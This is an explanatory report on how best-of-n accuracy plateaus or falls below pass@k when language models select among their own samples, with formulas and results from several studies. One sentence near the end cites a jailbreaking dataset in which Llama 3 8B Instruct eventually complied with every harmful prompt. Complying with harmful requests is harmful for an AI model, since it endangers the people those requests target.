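# Plateaus and declines in best-of-n accuracy when a language model verifies its own samples

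## What do best-of-n accuracy and pass@k measure?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over what could come next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so its answers to the same question are nearly identical. At higher temperatures, ten attempts at the same maths problem can end in several different answers, some right and some wrong. Best-of-n sampling uses this variety. The model answers the same question n times, and a selection step picks the one answer that the user sees.

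Each of the n answers is a candidate, and a verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. A verifier can be a program, such as unit tests that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. It can also be a reward model, which is a neural network trained to score answers, or a language model instructed to judge them. In self-verification, the model that produced the candidates also judges them, so no other model or program is needed.

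Pass@k, which some papers call coverage, is the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. Best-of-n accuracy is the probability that the one candidate selected from n is correct. The two can differ widely. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics. Pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model selected the answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

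### Pass@k

Suppose a model answers some problem correctly with probability p, and suppose its attempts are independent of one another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2, this gives 20% for one sample, 67% for five, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty. A lower p requires more samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that its 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, the chance of at least one success is 99% after two samples on the easiest problem, 84% after ten on the middle one, and 39% after a hundred on the hardest.

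Pass@k never decreases as k grows, because it only requires that at least one of the k candidates be correct. If one of the first ten candidates is correct, adding a wrong eleventh doesn't change that. If p is the probability that a single sample is correct, the curve is flat only when p is 0 or 1.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) derives pass@k for a benchmark with many problems as the average of the problems' separate curves. Averaging the p's first and putting the result into the formula is a mistake. For example, if two problems have p = 0.4 and p = 0, their average p is 0.2, which would give a pass@10 of 89%. The true figure is just under 50%, because sampling never solves the second problem.

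Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite pool. Chen and colleagues, who took the metric from 2019 work by Kulal and others, generated N = 200 samples per problem, counted the c that were correct, and computed

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized groups from the pool that contain no correct answer. Using c/N in place of p in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate. A proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that an unbiased one exists only if the pool holds at least k samples, so nobody can honestly extrapolate pass@1000 from 200 samples without adding some assumption about the shape of the curve. The estimator also needs independent draws from the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds broken when people put the number of test cases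 for one submission in the place of the number of attempts.

The value of p depends on the sampling temperature and on how correctness is judged. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since more varied samples are more likely to include a success. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning counts as a success, and at least one such guess is more likely over hundreds of samples. The 62-billion-parameter model in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had a pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH. After inspecting a sample of solutions by hand and allowing for such cases, the researchers claimed only that the true figure was above 68%.

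### Best-of-n accuracy

Chen and colleagues also described pass@k as the score of a best-of-k procedure in which an oracle that already knows which candidates are correct picks the answer. A tool that completes code as a programmer types has no oracle and must show one suggestion. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 Python problems with a single sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the unit tests as oracle. When they instead submitted the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

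That last number is a best-of-100 accuracy. The 33-point difference between it and 77.5% is the oracle gap, which is pass@k minus best-of-n accuracy on the same candidates. Best-of-1 accuracy equals pass@1 because there is only one candidate to select. For larger n, best-of-n accuracy cannot exceed pass@n, because a selector can only pick a correct answer if at least one candidate is correct.

Unlike pass@k, best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that shows why. Like the pass@k estimator, it uses a pool of N candidates, but it calculates how often the highest-scored of n candidates drawn at random from the pool is correct. If the pool is sorted from highest verifier score to lowest, the candidate at rank i is selected exactly when it is drawn and the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it. This happens in C(N − i, n − 1) of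 the C(N, n) possible sets of n candidates. Adding up these shares over the correct candidates gives best-of-n accuracy.

Suppose a verifier ranks a pool of four samples with a wrong answer first, correct answers second and third, and another wrong answer last. As n goes from 1 to 4, best-of-n accuracy is 50%, 50%, 25% and 0%, because larger draws are more likely to include the top-ranked wrong answer. Pass@k over the same pool is 50%, 83%, 100% and 100% as k goes from 1 to 4.

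### Two ways to select, and how a model judges

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, from ranking, which compares candidates and picks the best. They note that people often use "verifier" for both. The two procedures need separate names because the difference affects the shape of the curves.

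Accept/reject selection submits a candidate the verifier marked correct, usually the first or a random one. It also needs a rule for when the verifier rejects every candidate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, allowed up to ten attempts and kept the last if none passed, while Stroebl and colleagues submitted nothing and scored the problem as zero. At small n, the choice of rule can noticeably shift the accuracy curve.

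Top-score selection scores every candidate and submits the one with the highest score, as in the four-candidate pool above. A threshold turns scores into yes-or-no verdicts, for example by accepting anything rated 8 or more. A yes-or-no verdict is itself a score with only two values, so top-score selection on such verdicts chooses at random among the accepted candidates.

In self-verification, a model judges its own samples under a different prompt. It sees the question and one candidate, but no reference answer. Lu and colleagues told the model that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer, had it reason step by step, and required it to finish with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several formats in *Mind the Gap*. In one, the model writes no reasoning, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Correct" divided by the combined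 probability of "Correct" and "Incorrect". In others, the model gives a justification of up to 50 words and then a verdict, or a mark from 1 to 10. They also ran a knockout tournament in which the model compares candidates in pairs until one is left. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares selectors, including one that uses the confidence the model states in words and one that has the model choose directly from all the candidates.

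Scores out of ten distinguish between samples less finely than the scale suggests. For every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted, the most common score was 10, so choosing the highest-scoring sample leaves many ties to break.

### How good is a judge? An example with 100 answers

Suppose a model produces 100 answers to one problem, 20 of them correct, and then judges each.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
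|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, here 18/20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong candidate, here 24/80, or 30%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 18/42, or about 43%.

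Most people would call this a decent judge. It catches nine correct answers in ten and throws out 70% of the wrong ones. Yet more than half of what it accepts is wrong, because there were four wrong answers for every correct one to begin with. In general, if p is the share of correct answers before judging,

precision = (p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

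The same calculation is easier to remember as odds. Before judging, the odds that an answer is correct are 20 to 80. If the judge accepts the answer, those odds are multiplied by the true-positive rate over the false-positive rate, here 90/30 = 3, giving 60 to 80, the same as 18 to 24. If a judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the multiplier is 1 and its verdicts don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

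Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to how useful a judge is for selection. The judge in the table is right 74 times out of 100, but a judge that rejected everything would be right 80 times and useless for selection. Lu and colleagues found that, across their models, verification accuracy did not reliably predict how much a verifier would help. They also compute these rates over whole datasets, which hides variation between problems. A judge with a false-positive rate of 10% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones can be reported as having a single rate somewhere in between.

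### Two terms with two meanings

"False-positive rate" in this literature can mean either of two quantities from the table. Lu and colleagues use it for the chance of accepting a wrong answer, 24/80. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* uses it for the share of apparently correct answers that are bad, which corresponds to 24/42, or 57%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it both ways. Its formal definition is the chance of accepting a wrong answer, but its table headed "False-Positive Rates" gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

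The two numbers also change differently when the problem gets easier. On a problem where 80 of 100 answers are correct, the same judge accepts 72 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. Its chance of accepting a wrong answer is still 30%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong drops from 57% to 8%. From here on, "false-positive rate" always means the chance of accepting a wrong answer, and "the share of accepted answers that are wrong" means one minus precision.

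"Generation-verification gap" is even more confusing, because researchers use it for two different quantities. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define it as pass@k minus the accuracy of the selected answers, which is the oracle gap, and they want it to be small. Song and colleagues define it as the accuracy of a model's answers after the model has filtered them, minus their accuracy before, and they want it to be large. Lu and colleagues call nearly the same quantity "verifier gain". This report uses the term "judgment advantage" for how much more accurate the answers a model accepts are than the answers it produces.

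In the 100-answer example, the judge's judgment advantage is 43% minus 20%, or about 23 points. If the judge applies accept/reject selection to ten new candidates and its verdicts on them are independent, it submits a correct answer about 43% of the time. Pass@10 is 89%, so the oracle gap is about 47 points.

### Why the curves matter

For some tasks, there is good reason to expect a model to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Solving a Sudoku takes search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking over each row, column and box. The case is weaker for questions of fact because, as Lu and colleagues note, recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

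There are several ways to turn a judgment advantage into better answers. Song and colleagues focus on training the model on the answers it has accepted, but this changes the model and adds complications. For example, a retrained model may score higher merely because it has learned the expected answer format. Selection is simpler because it leaves the model unchanged and uses only computing time, so any gain in accuracy must come from the judging. How much of the advantage selection can deliver depends on the rule and on n. With accept/reject selection, accuracy approaches the verifier's precision as n grows.

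## What happens to accuracy when models pick among their own samples?

In some experiments, best-of-n accuracy was still rising at the largest n the researchers tried. In others it leveled off well below pass@k, or peaked and then fell. Whether it is rising, flat or falling, best-of-n accuracy can also be lower than the accuracy of majority voting, which some papers call self-consistency. Majority voting submits the final answer that appears most often among the candidates. It uses the same samples and needs no verifier, so a verifier that does worse than a vote adds computing time and lowers accuracy.

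### Trained verifiers and votes

The earliest of these curves shows a decline. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on the GSM8K training problems, then drew 100 solutions from it for each of those problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right and trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, to predict the label. On the test problems, they submitted the solution that the verifier rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. They attribute the fall to larger searches eventually turning up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

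Cobbe and colleagues found that selecting solutions with a verifier still raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They ran most of their tests with 100 solutions per problem, which was enough to get most of the gain. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which made them suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues and did not check the reasoning thoroughly.

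Brown and colleagues found a plateau instead. They took the 10,000 samples per problem that they had used to measure pass@k, from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct, and tried three ways of selecting an answer on GSM8K and MATH: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by that score. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples, while pass@k kept rising to above 95%. They put the plateau at several hundred samples in their abstract, but the difference hardly matters for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, where the best selector gained less than a point between 100 and 10,000 samples.

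Voting levels off once there are enough samples to show which answer the model gives most often, and a rare correct answer never wins. A reward model could in principle avoid this limit by giving its top score to a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 samples. To check whether the correct samples contained anything a verifier could recognise, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning in 105 correct GSM8K samples from the smaller model. They found it sound in more than 90%, even on problems the model rarely solved, but the reward model still failed to pick it out.

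Neither study had a model judge its own samples. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on thousands of labelled solutions, and Brown and colleagues used voting and a separate reward model. A model that verifies its own samples usually has only a prompt to guide it.

### Tournaments and thresholds

The knockout tournament of Song and colleagues directly produces a self-verified best-of-n curve. Each survivor of r rounds is the winner among 2^r candidates, so each extra round doubles n. They ran the tournament on GSM8K with 21 base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

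Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before. Song and colleagues attribute this to judging errors, which are more likely to favor the answers that remain late in a tournament. After five rounds, equivalent to best-of-32, the median gain over a single answer was 2.2 points. Yi-1.5 9B gained the most, going from 61.0% to 68.9%. Accuracy fell for three models, by 1.0 point for Qwen-1.5 32B and by 0.4 points each for Qwen-1.5 1.8B and Llama-3.1 70B. These losses are small, but each tournament took 31 comparisons and did not improve these models' accuracy.

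Song and colleagues also varied how strictly the model filtered its answers. Keeping only the top fifth of a model's answers is much like choosing the best of five, so tightening the threshold is roughly equivalent to raising n. For two of their three judging methods, they describe the accuracy gain over unfiltered answers as a concave function of the threshold, rising in shrinking steps to a peak and then falling. These methods are the tournament, where the threshold is the number of rounds, and the multiple-choice format, which scores an answer by the probability of the word "Correct". On GSM8K with the multiple-choice format, moving from the top 30% of answers to the top 20% reduced the gain for 20 of the 21 models. The reduction was less than half a point for 14 of those, but Qwen-1.5 14B went from 2.0 points below its unfiltered accuracy to 5.6 points below.

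With the third method, a mark out of ten, the gain instead kept increasing as the threshold rose, and requiring at least a 9 rather than an 8 helped 18 of the 21 models. The scale left little room for a decline, however, because it stops at 10 and no threshold could separate the many answers that the model had rated perfect.

These results are a limited guide to today's systems. Each model judged each answer only once, so much of the error may be noise that repeated judgments would average out. When Song and colleagues repeated some of the measurements on chat-tuned models, the patterns were noisier.

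Best-of-n accuracy can also fall below single-answer accuracy when the model changes and n stays fixed. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) tracks how well models select among their own answers over successive epochs (passes through the training data) of self-training. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy declined during training, and after eight epochs it was lower than single-answer accuracy.

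### A self-verified curve that kept rising

The best evidence for continued gains comes from an experiment that used far more computing time for judging. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from September 2024, write 200 candidates per question at a high temperature and then judge each one 50 times. For each judgment, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, checked it for errors, and judged it correct or incorrect. A candidate's score was the share of its verdicts that were "correct". The highest-scoring candidate won unless the top three scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer. In that case, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the candidate that won the most pairings became the answer.

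The tests covered MATH, 15 problems from the 2024 AIME (a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students), and six sets of questions from LiveBench, a benchmark of maths and reasoning. Each figure in the table is the percentage of questions solved in a single run with 200 candidates.

| Task | Questions | Majority vote | Self-verification | Pass@200 | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
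| MATH | 500 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 5.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 20.0 |
| LiveBench: Web of Lies | 49 | 75.5 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 8.2 |
| LiveBench: Zebra Puzzle | 46 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 97.8 | 30.4 |
| LiveBench: Spatial | 45 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 95.6 | 48.9 |
| LiveBench: Competition | 71 | 66.2 | 83.1 | 93.0 | 9.9 |
| LiveBench: AMPS Hard | 85 | 70.6 | 77.7 | 91.8 | 14.1 |
| LiveBench: Olympiad | 44 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 45.5 | 22.8 |

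With a single sample, the same model solved 1 of the 15 AIME problems and 85.2% of the MATH problems. Self-verification beat voting on every set except Olympiad, often by a wide margin. The oracle gap, which is how much more often the candidates included a correct answer than the model submitted one, was also large on several sets. On the spatial questions, the model's 200 candidates included a correct answer 96% of the time, but it submitted one less than half the time.

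Zhao and colleagues drew the curves by taking random subsets of the 200 candidates, selecting from each subset by average score without the pairwise comparisons, and averaging over 20 repetitions. On AIME and the LiveBench reasoning questions, the accuracy of this selection method kept improving with n after voting had stalled. Voting did no better on AIME with 10,000 samples than with 50. They concluded that 200 candidates had not exhausted the gains on any of their four benchmarks, counting LiveBench maths and LiveBench reasoning separately.

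One AIME problem shows how self-verification can keep improving with more samples when majority voting cannot. Of 200 answers to a counting problem, 124 were 1 and only one was the correct answer, 601, so voting chose 1. The model's verification scores were 0.98 for the correct solution, 0.76 for the best-scoring wrong answer, and 0.36 for the most common answer. A pool of 20 candidates would usually have missed the correct solution, so on problems like this one, accuracy rises with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution (a higher pass@k).

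Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the judging itself improved with n, using only questions with at least one correct candidate. Accuracy on these questions rose with n, even though extra candidates include more wrong answers that the verifier might prefer. They attribute this rise, which they call "implicit scaling", to larger samples also containing better-written correct solutions, since a rigorous solution is easier to verify than a correct but sloppy one. However, the comparison left out questions that voting over all 200 candidates answered correctly, where accuracy has the most room to fall as the pool grows. The effect may therefore be weaker on a full benchmark.

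Extrapolating the rising curves is risky for three reasons. AIME has only 15 questions, so the lead over voting there comes from four problems. The right-hand ends of the curves depend on one pool of 200 candidates per question, because every subset of size 200 is the whole pool. And an n of 200 may be too small to show a downturn, since Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was still improving at 200 solutions and did not start to decline until after 400.

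Going further would be expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 200 candidates with 50 judgments each take about 130 million tokens per AIME question, or around $650 at the prices of the time. On the other benchmarks, they reduced the cost by first judging each candidate 10 times and discarding those with an average score below 0.2. They estimate that this lowers the cost to about $200 per question, or $12 if a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, does the judging.

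### What comparing and rewriting added

Selection by average score alone solved 457 of the 500 MATH questions, and adding the pairwise comparisons raised this to 467. The comparisons also raised the number solved from 125 to 135 of 200 on LiveBench maths, from 94 to 97 of 140 on LiveBench reasoning, and from 7 to 8 of 15 on AIME.

Comparisons helped most where the model scored candidates too generously to separate them. On MATH, the three best candidates for a question had an average score of nearly 0.9. Language models often miss an error when they read a solution on its own, but they do better when shown where to look. A judge comparing two solutions can look for an error at the step where they diverge. *V1* (2026) similarly attributes a "calibration collapse" to scoring solutions in isolation and finds that models select better among their own answers as they make more pairwise comparisons.

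The case for rewriting is weaker. Zhao and colleagues did not measure its effect on final accuracy. They tested verification prompts on 1,080 candidate solutions to 54 hard MATH problems and 120 solutions to 6 AIME problems, and counted how often the model rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones. Their labels for these two errors are the reverse of the usual ones. With the rewriting instruction, the model rejected 14% of the correct MATH solutions and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. Without it, those rates were 16% and 18%. On AIME, dropping the instruction raised the two error rates from 7% each to 11% and 12%, but that is only six problems. A version that checked pieces of each solution in separate conversations did worse than either on MATH, rejecting 19% of the correct solutions and accepting 23% of the wrong ones.

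### Falling behind a majority vote

Without the comparisons, self-verification solved 457 MATH questions and voting solved 460. A single sample from Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 85% of the time on this benchmark, so the correct answer was usually the most common one and voting usually picked it. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate ignores how many other candidates agree with it. On AIME, the correct answer was often rare, so voting helped little and self-verification scored twice as high.

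The full procedure fell behind only on the Olympiad set, by one question out of 44. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the unusual design of these questions, which doesn't suit their verification procedure. When Gemini 1.5 Flash generated and judged its own candidates, it tied with voting on LiveBench reasoning, at 84 of 140. Voting can also do worse than a single sample. On LiveBench maths, the Flash model solved 96 of 200 questions with one sample, 92 with a vote over 200 samples, and 104 with self-verification.

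A model can also help select among its samples without judging them. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation and high when it spreads probability over many. They submitted the candidate with the lowest typical entropy towards the end of its text. Over seven datasets in mathematics, reasoning and coding, this method had the better median accuracy, 47.7%, and voting had the better mean, 46.0%. The two methods performed about equally and neither uses tokens on judging, so they set a baseline for self-verification. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares verifiers with voting on questions about videos.

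### Reasoning models

Most of the self-verified evidence above comes from models that answer directly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may judge better. Zhao and colleagues tested other models on solutions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had found difficult to judge. GPT-4o recognised a wrong solution shown on its own 31% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, against 69% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When asked which of two solutions was correct, GPT-4o scored 43%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56% and o1-preview 84.5%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures can't be turned into a best-of-n curve, because the cases were hard and the models were judging another model's answers. But they suggest that a reasoning model's curve could look quite different from Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

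A more recent experiment gives a few points on such a curve. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 118 scientific problems in which a model receives real data and must propose a formula that explains them. GPT-5.4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, attempted each problem in 20 independent runs of up to 30 steps, using Python to fit and compare formulas. The final formula from each run is a candidate.

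These candidates each get two scores instead of being marked right or wrong. The first measures how well the candidate predicts data that the model never saw, on a scale where the best published formula scores 50 and a perfect prediction scores 100. The second is the share of scientific requirements the candidate meets, such as staying positive where a negative value would make no sense. The equivalent of pass@k is the score of the best available candidate on each measure.

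The model received the problem description, the training data and five of its own candidate formulas, and picked one. It did this for four groups of five, which gives the result for n = 5, and then chose among the four winners, which gives the result for n = 20. Between n = 5 and n = 20, the best available candidate improved by 4.5 points on prediction and 5.3 points on the scientific requirements, but the selected candidates improved by less than 2 points on either measure. Huang and colleagues also report results for n = 1, but these come from a separate run, so the comparison between n = 1 and n = 5 is less clean.

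Huang and colleagues found that for 60% of the model's choices, another formula in the same group of five was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The missed gains therefore can't be due only to groups where no single formula was best on both measures. A formula picked at random would often be beaten in the same way, though, so the 60% doesn't show that the model chose worse than chance.

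The scores for the scientific requirements also need some care, because GPT-5.4-mini assigned those too, at a higher reasoning setting. Huang and colleagues found that its marks agreed with those of five human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Still, mistakes that the model misses both when selecting and when marking would not lower its scores. The prediction scores avoid this problem because they come from held-out data, and they show the same slow improvement.

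The model also passed over better formulas within a single run. On 66 of the problems, Huang and colleagues recovered the intermediate formulas that models had tried and scored them on the held-out data. The best formula in a GPT-5.4-mini run scored on average 14 points higher than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, much stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. No model could close this gap completely, because models must choose without seeing the held-out data. But the stronger models faced the same restriction, so it alone does not explain GPT-5.4-mini's larger gap.

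## Why does accuracy flatten while pass@k keeps rising?

As the model draws more samples, the number of correct answers and the number of wrong answers that the verifier accepts grow in the same proportion. Pass@k keeps rising because it only requires at least one sample to be correct. Best-of-n accuracy also depends on the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't change with the number of samples. For accept/reject selection, this reasoning gives an exact formula for best-of-n accuracy as n grows.

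### The success formula

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier has true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f. A candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

Suppose the system submits the first candidate that the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects all N candidates, the system submits nothing and scores zero. The first candidate brings success with probability a. The second matters only if the verifier rejected the first, so it adds a(1 − s). The third adds a(1 − s)^2, and so on. The sum of this geometric series is

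S_N = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N − 1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula for a system that submits a random accepted candidate. The result is the same for a system that submits the first accepted candidate, because shuffling the candidates and taking the first accepted one is the same as picking an accepted one at random.

The first factor in the formula, a/s, is the verifier's precision on this problem, and it doesn't depend on N. The second, 1 − (1 − s)^N, is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Accuracy therefore rises towards a/s and levels off there, which is why a/s is called the precision ceiling. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the same two factors as part of a general theory of combining unreliable problem-solvers.

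The judge from the 100-answer example had p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. This gives a = 0.18, s = 0.42 and a ceiling of 0.18/0.42, or 43%. The last row of the table shows the same judge if it never accepted a wrong answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Samples (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@N | 20 | 36 | 59 | 83 | 97 |
| Verifier accepts at least one candidate | 42 | 66 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
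| Accuracy of the submitted answer (S_N) | 18 | 28 | 38 | 42 | 43 |
| Accuracy if f were 0 | 18 | 33 | 55 | 80 | 96 |

Going from 4 to 16 samples raises pass@k by 38 points but accuracy by only 5. By the fourth sample, the judge has already accepted an answer 89% of the time, and most of those answers are wrong. More samples can help only in the remaining 11% of cases.

A system that submits the first accepted candidate can stop sampling at that point. Aksu gives the average number of candidates drawn as (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s, which is never more than 1/s. In the example, that is about 2.4 candidates, whether the limit is 16 or a million. Iyengar used this early stopping in simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with the public test cases as the verifier. It gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computing. When the planning method also moved the saved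 computing to problems with no accepted program yet, success rose by 0.56 points on average.

### Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows for any t above zero. Rejecting some correct answers only increases the number of samples needed. With p = 0.2, a perfect verifier needs 11 samples to reach 90% accuracy, one that misses a tenth of the correct answers needs 12, and one that misses 55% needs 25. Stroebl and colleagues make this point about proof checkers, which may fail to confirm a valid proof but never pass an invalid one. The exception would be a problem where the verifier rejects every correct solution, and Stroebl and colleagues are unsure whether this happens in practice.

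False positives limit accuracy no matter how many samples the model draws. In the example, lowering the false-positive rate f from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the limit from 43% to 60%, and lowering f to 0.03 raises it to 88%.

Once f is above zero, though, false negatives also lower the ceiling. As in the odds calculation for the 100-answer example, the verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio t/f. Halving t from 0.9 to 0.45 or doubling f from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 43% to 27%. But there is more to gain from reducing f. Raising t from 0.9 to its maximum of 1 lifts the ceiling by less than 3 points, while cutting f towards zero lifts it towards 100%.

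So the best verifier for a few samples may not be the best one for many. For example, a stricter judge with t = 0.45 and f = 0.05 submits a correct answer only 9% of the time with a single sample, half as often as the original judge. But its ceiling is 69%, and it overtakes the original judge at seven samples.

Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. A 32-billion-parameter coding agent wrote the patches, and a language model estimated the probability that each was correct. When the agent wrote one patch per issue, submitting only patches rated at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method selected no filter for one patch per issue, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter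 one for four or more.

False positives also do little harm when N is small enough. Iyengar proves that eliminating them while keeping t the same would raise S_N by at most N × f × (1 − p). Eliminating them can change the submission only if the verifier accepted at least one wrong candidate, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single candidate, which is f × (1 − p). In the example problem, with f = 0.01 and four samples, accuracy is 54.1%, against 54.8% with no false positives.

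Iyengar sums this up by saying that small budgets behave as if the verifier were perfect. This slightly overstates the case, because the verifier still rejects some correct answers, and how small the budget must be depends on f. The shortfall stays minor up to about ten samples when f = 0.01, but it is already 17 points at four samples when f = 0.3.

### Why accuracy levels off long before pass@k

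On a single problem, accuracy usually approaches its ceiling faster than pass@k approaches 100%, because a lenient verifier accepts an answer sooner than the model produces a correct one. The difference is largest on hard problems. On a problem with p = 0.001, pass@k takes about 4,600 samples to reach 99%. With the example judge, accuracy takes 13 samples to reach 99% of its ceiling, which is 0.3%. After 1,000 samples, the candidates include a correct answer 63% of the time, but the system submits one 0.3% of the time.

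Iyengar also bounds how quickly accuracy on a whole benchmark reaches its plateau. If the false-positive rate is at least f₀ on every problem, and f₀ is no larger than t, the gap to the plateau after N samples is at most (1 − f₀)^N times the plateau's height. With f₀ = 0.1, accuracy after 50 samples is within 0.6% of the plateau. The bound doesn't depend on p, so it holds however hard the problems are.

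Pass@k rises much more slowly on a benchmark than on a typical single problem. If each sample solves a problem with probability p = 0.2, every ten extra samples cut the chance of having no correct answer to about a tenth of what it was. If a benchmark's solve rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems without a correct answer after k samples is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 samples and 1% after 99. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many samples, because the easy problems are solved early and the remaining ones have very small p.

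Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that this explains the curves that Brown and colleagues measured. They used Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the chance of having no correct answer fell exponentially with k, as the formula for pass@k predicts. Averaged over the problems, it fell roughly as a power law, k^(−b) for some constant b. (Strictly, they track the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is nearly equal to the failure rate once pass@k is high.)

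They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only when the density of solve rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). If b is 0.3, ten times as many samples only halve the share of unsolved problems. The same analysis explains an exception in a separate dataset of jailbreaking attempts, which try to make a model comply with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct eventually complied with every prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no group of nearly impossible prompts, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

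In Iyengar's figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, differences in difficulty between problems make pass@k much lower even at small k. On average, the model solves a problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, pass@10 would be 96%. With the measured solve rate of each problem, it is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Pass@k can keep rising to very large k. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually produce a correct answer to every problem. Pythia-160M, a small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000.

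These late gains in pass@k barely affect accuracy, because they come from the problems where precision is lowest. On a problem with p = 0.001, even a much better judge than the one in the example, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, has a ceiling of only 8%. To raise the ceiling to 50%, the judge would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in 1,100.
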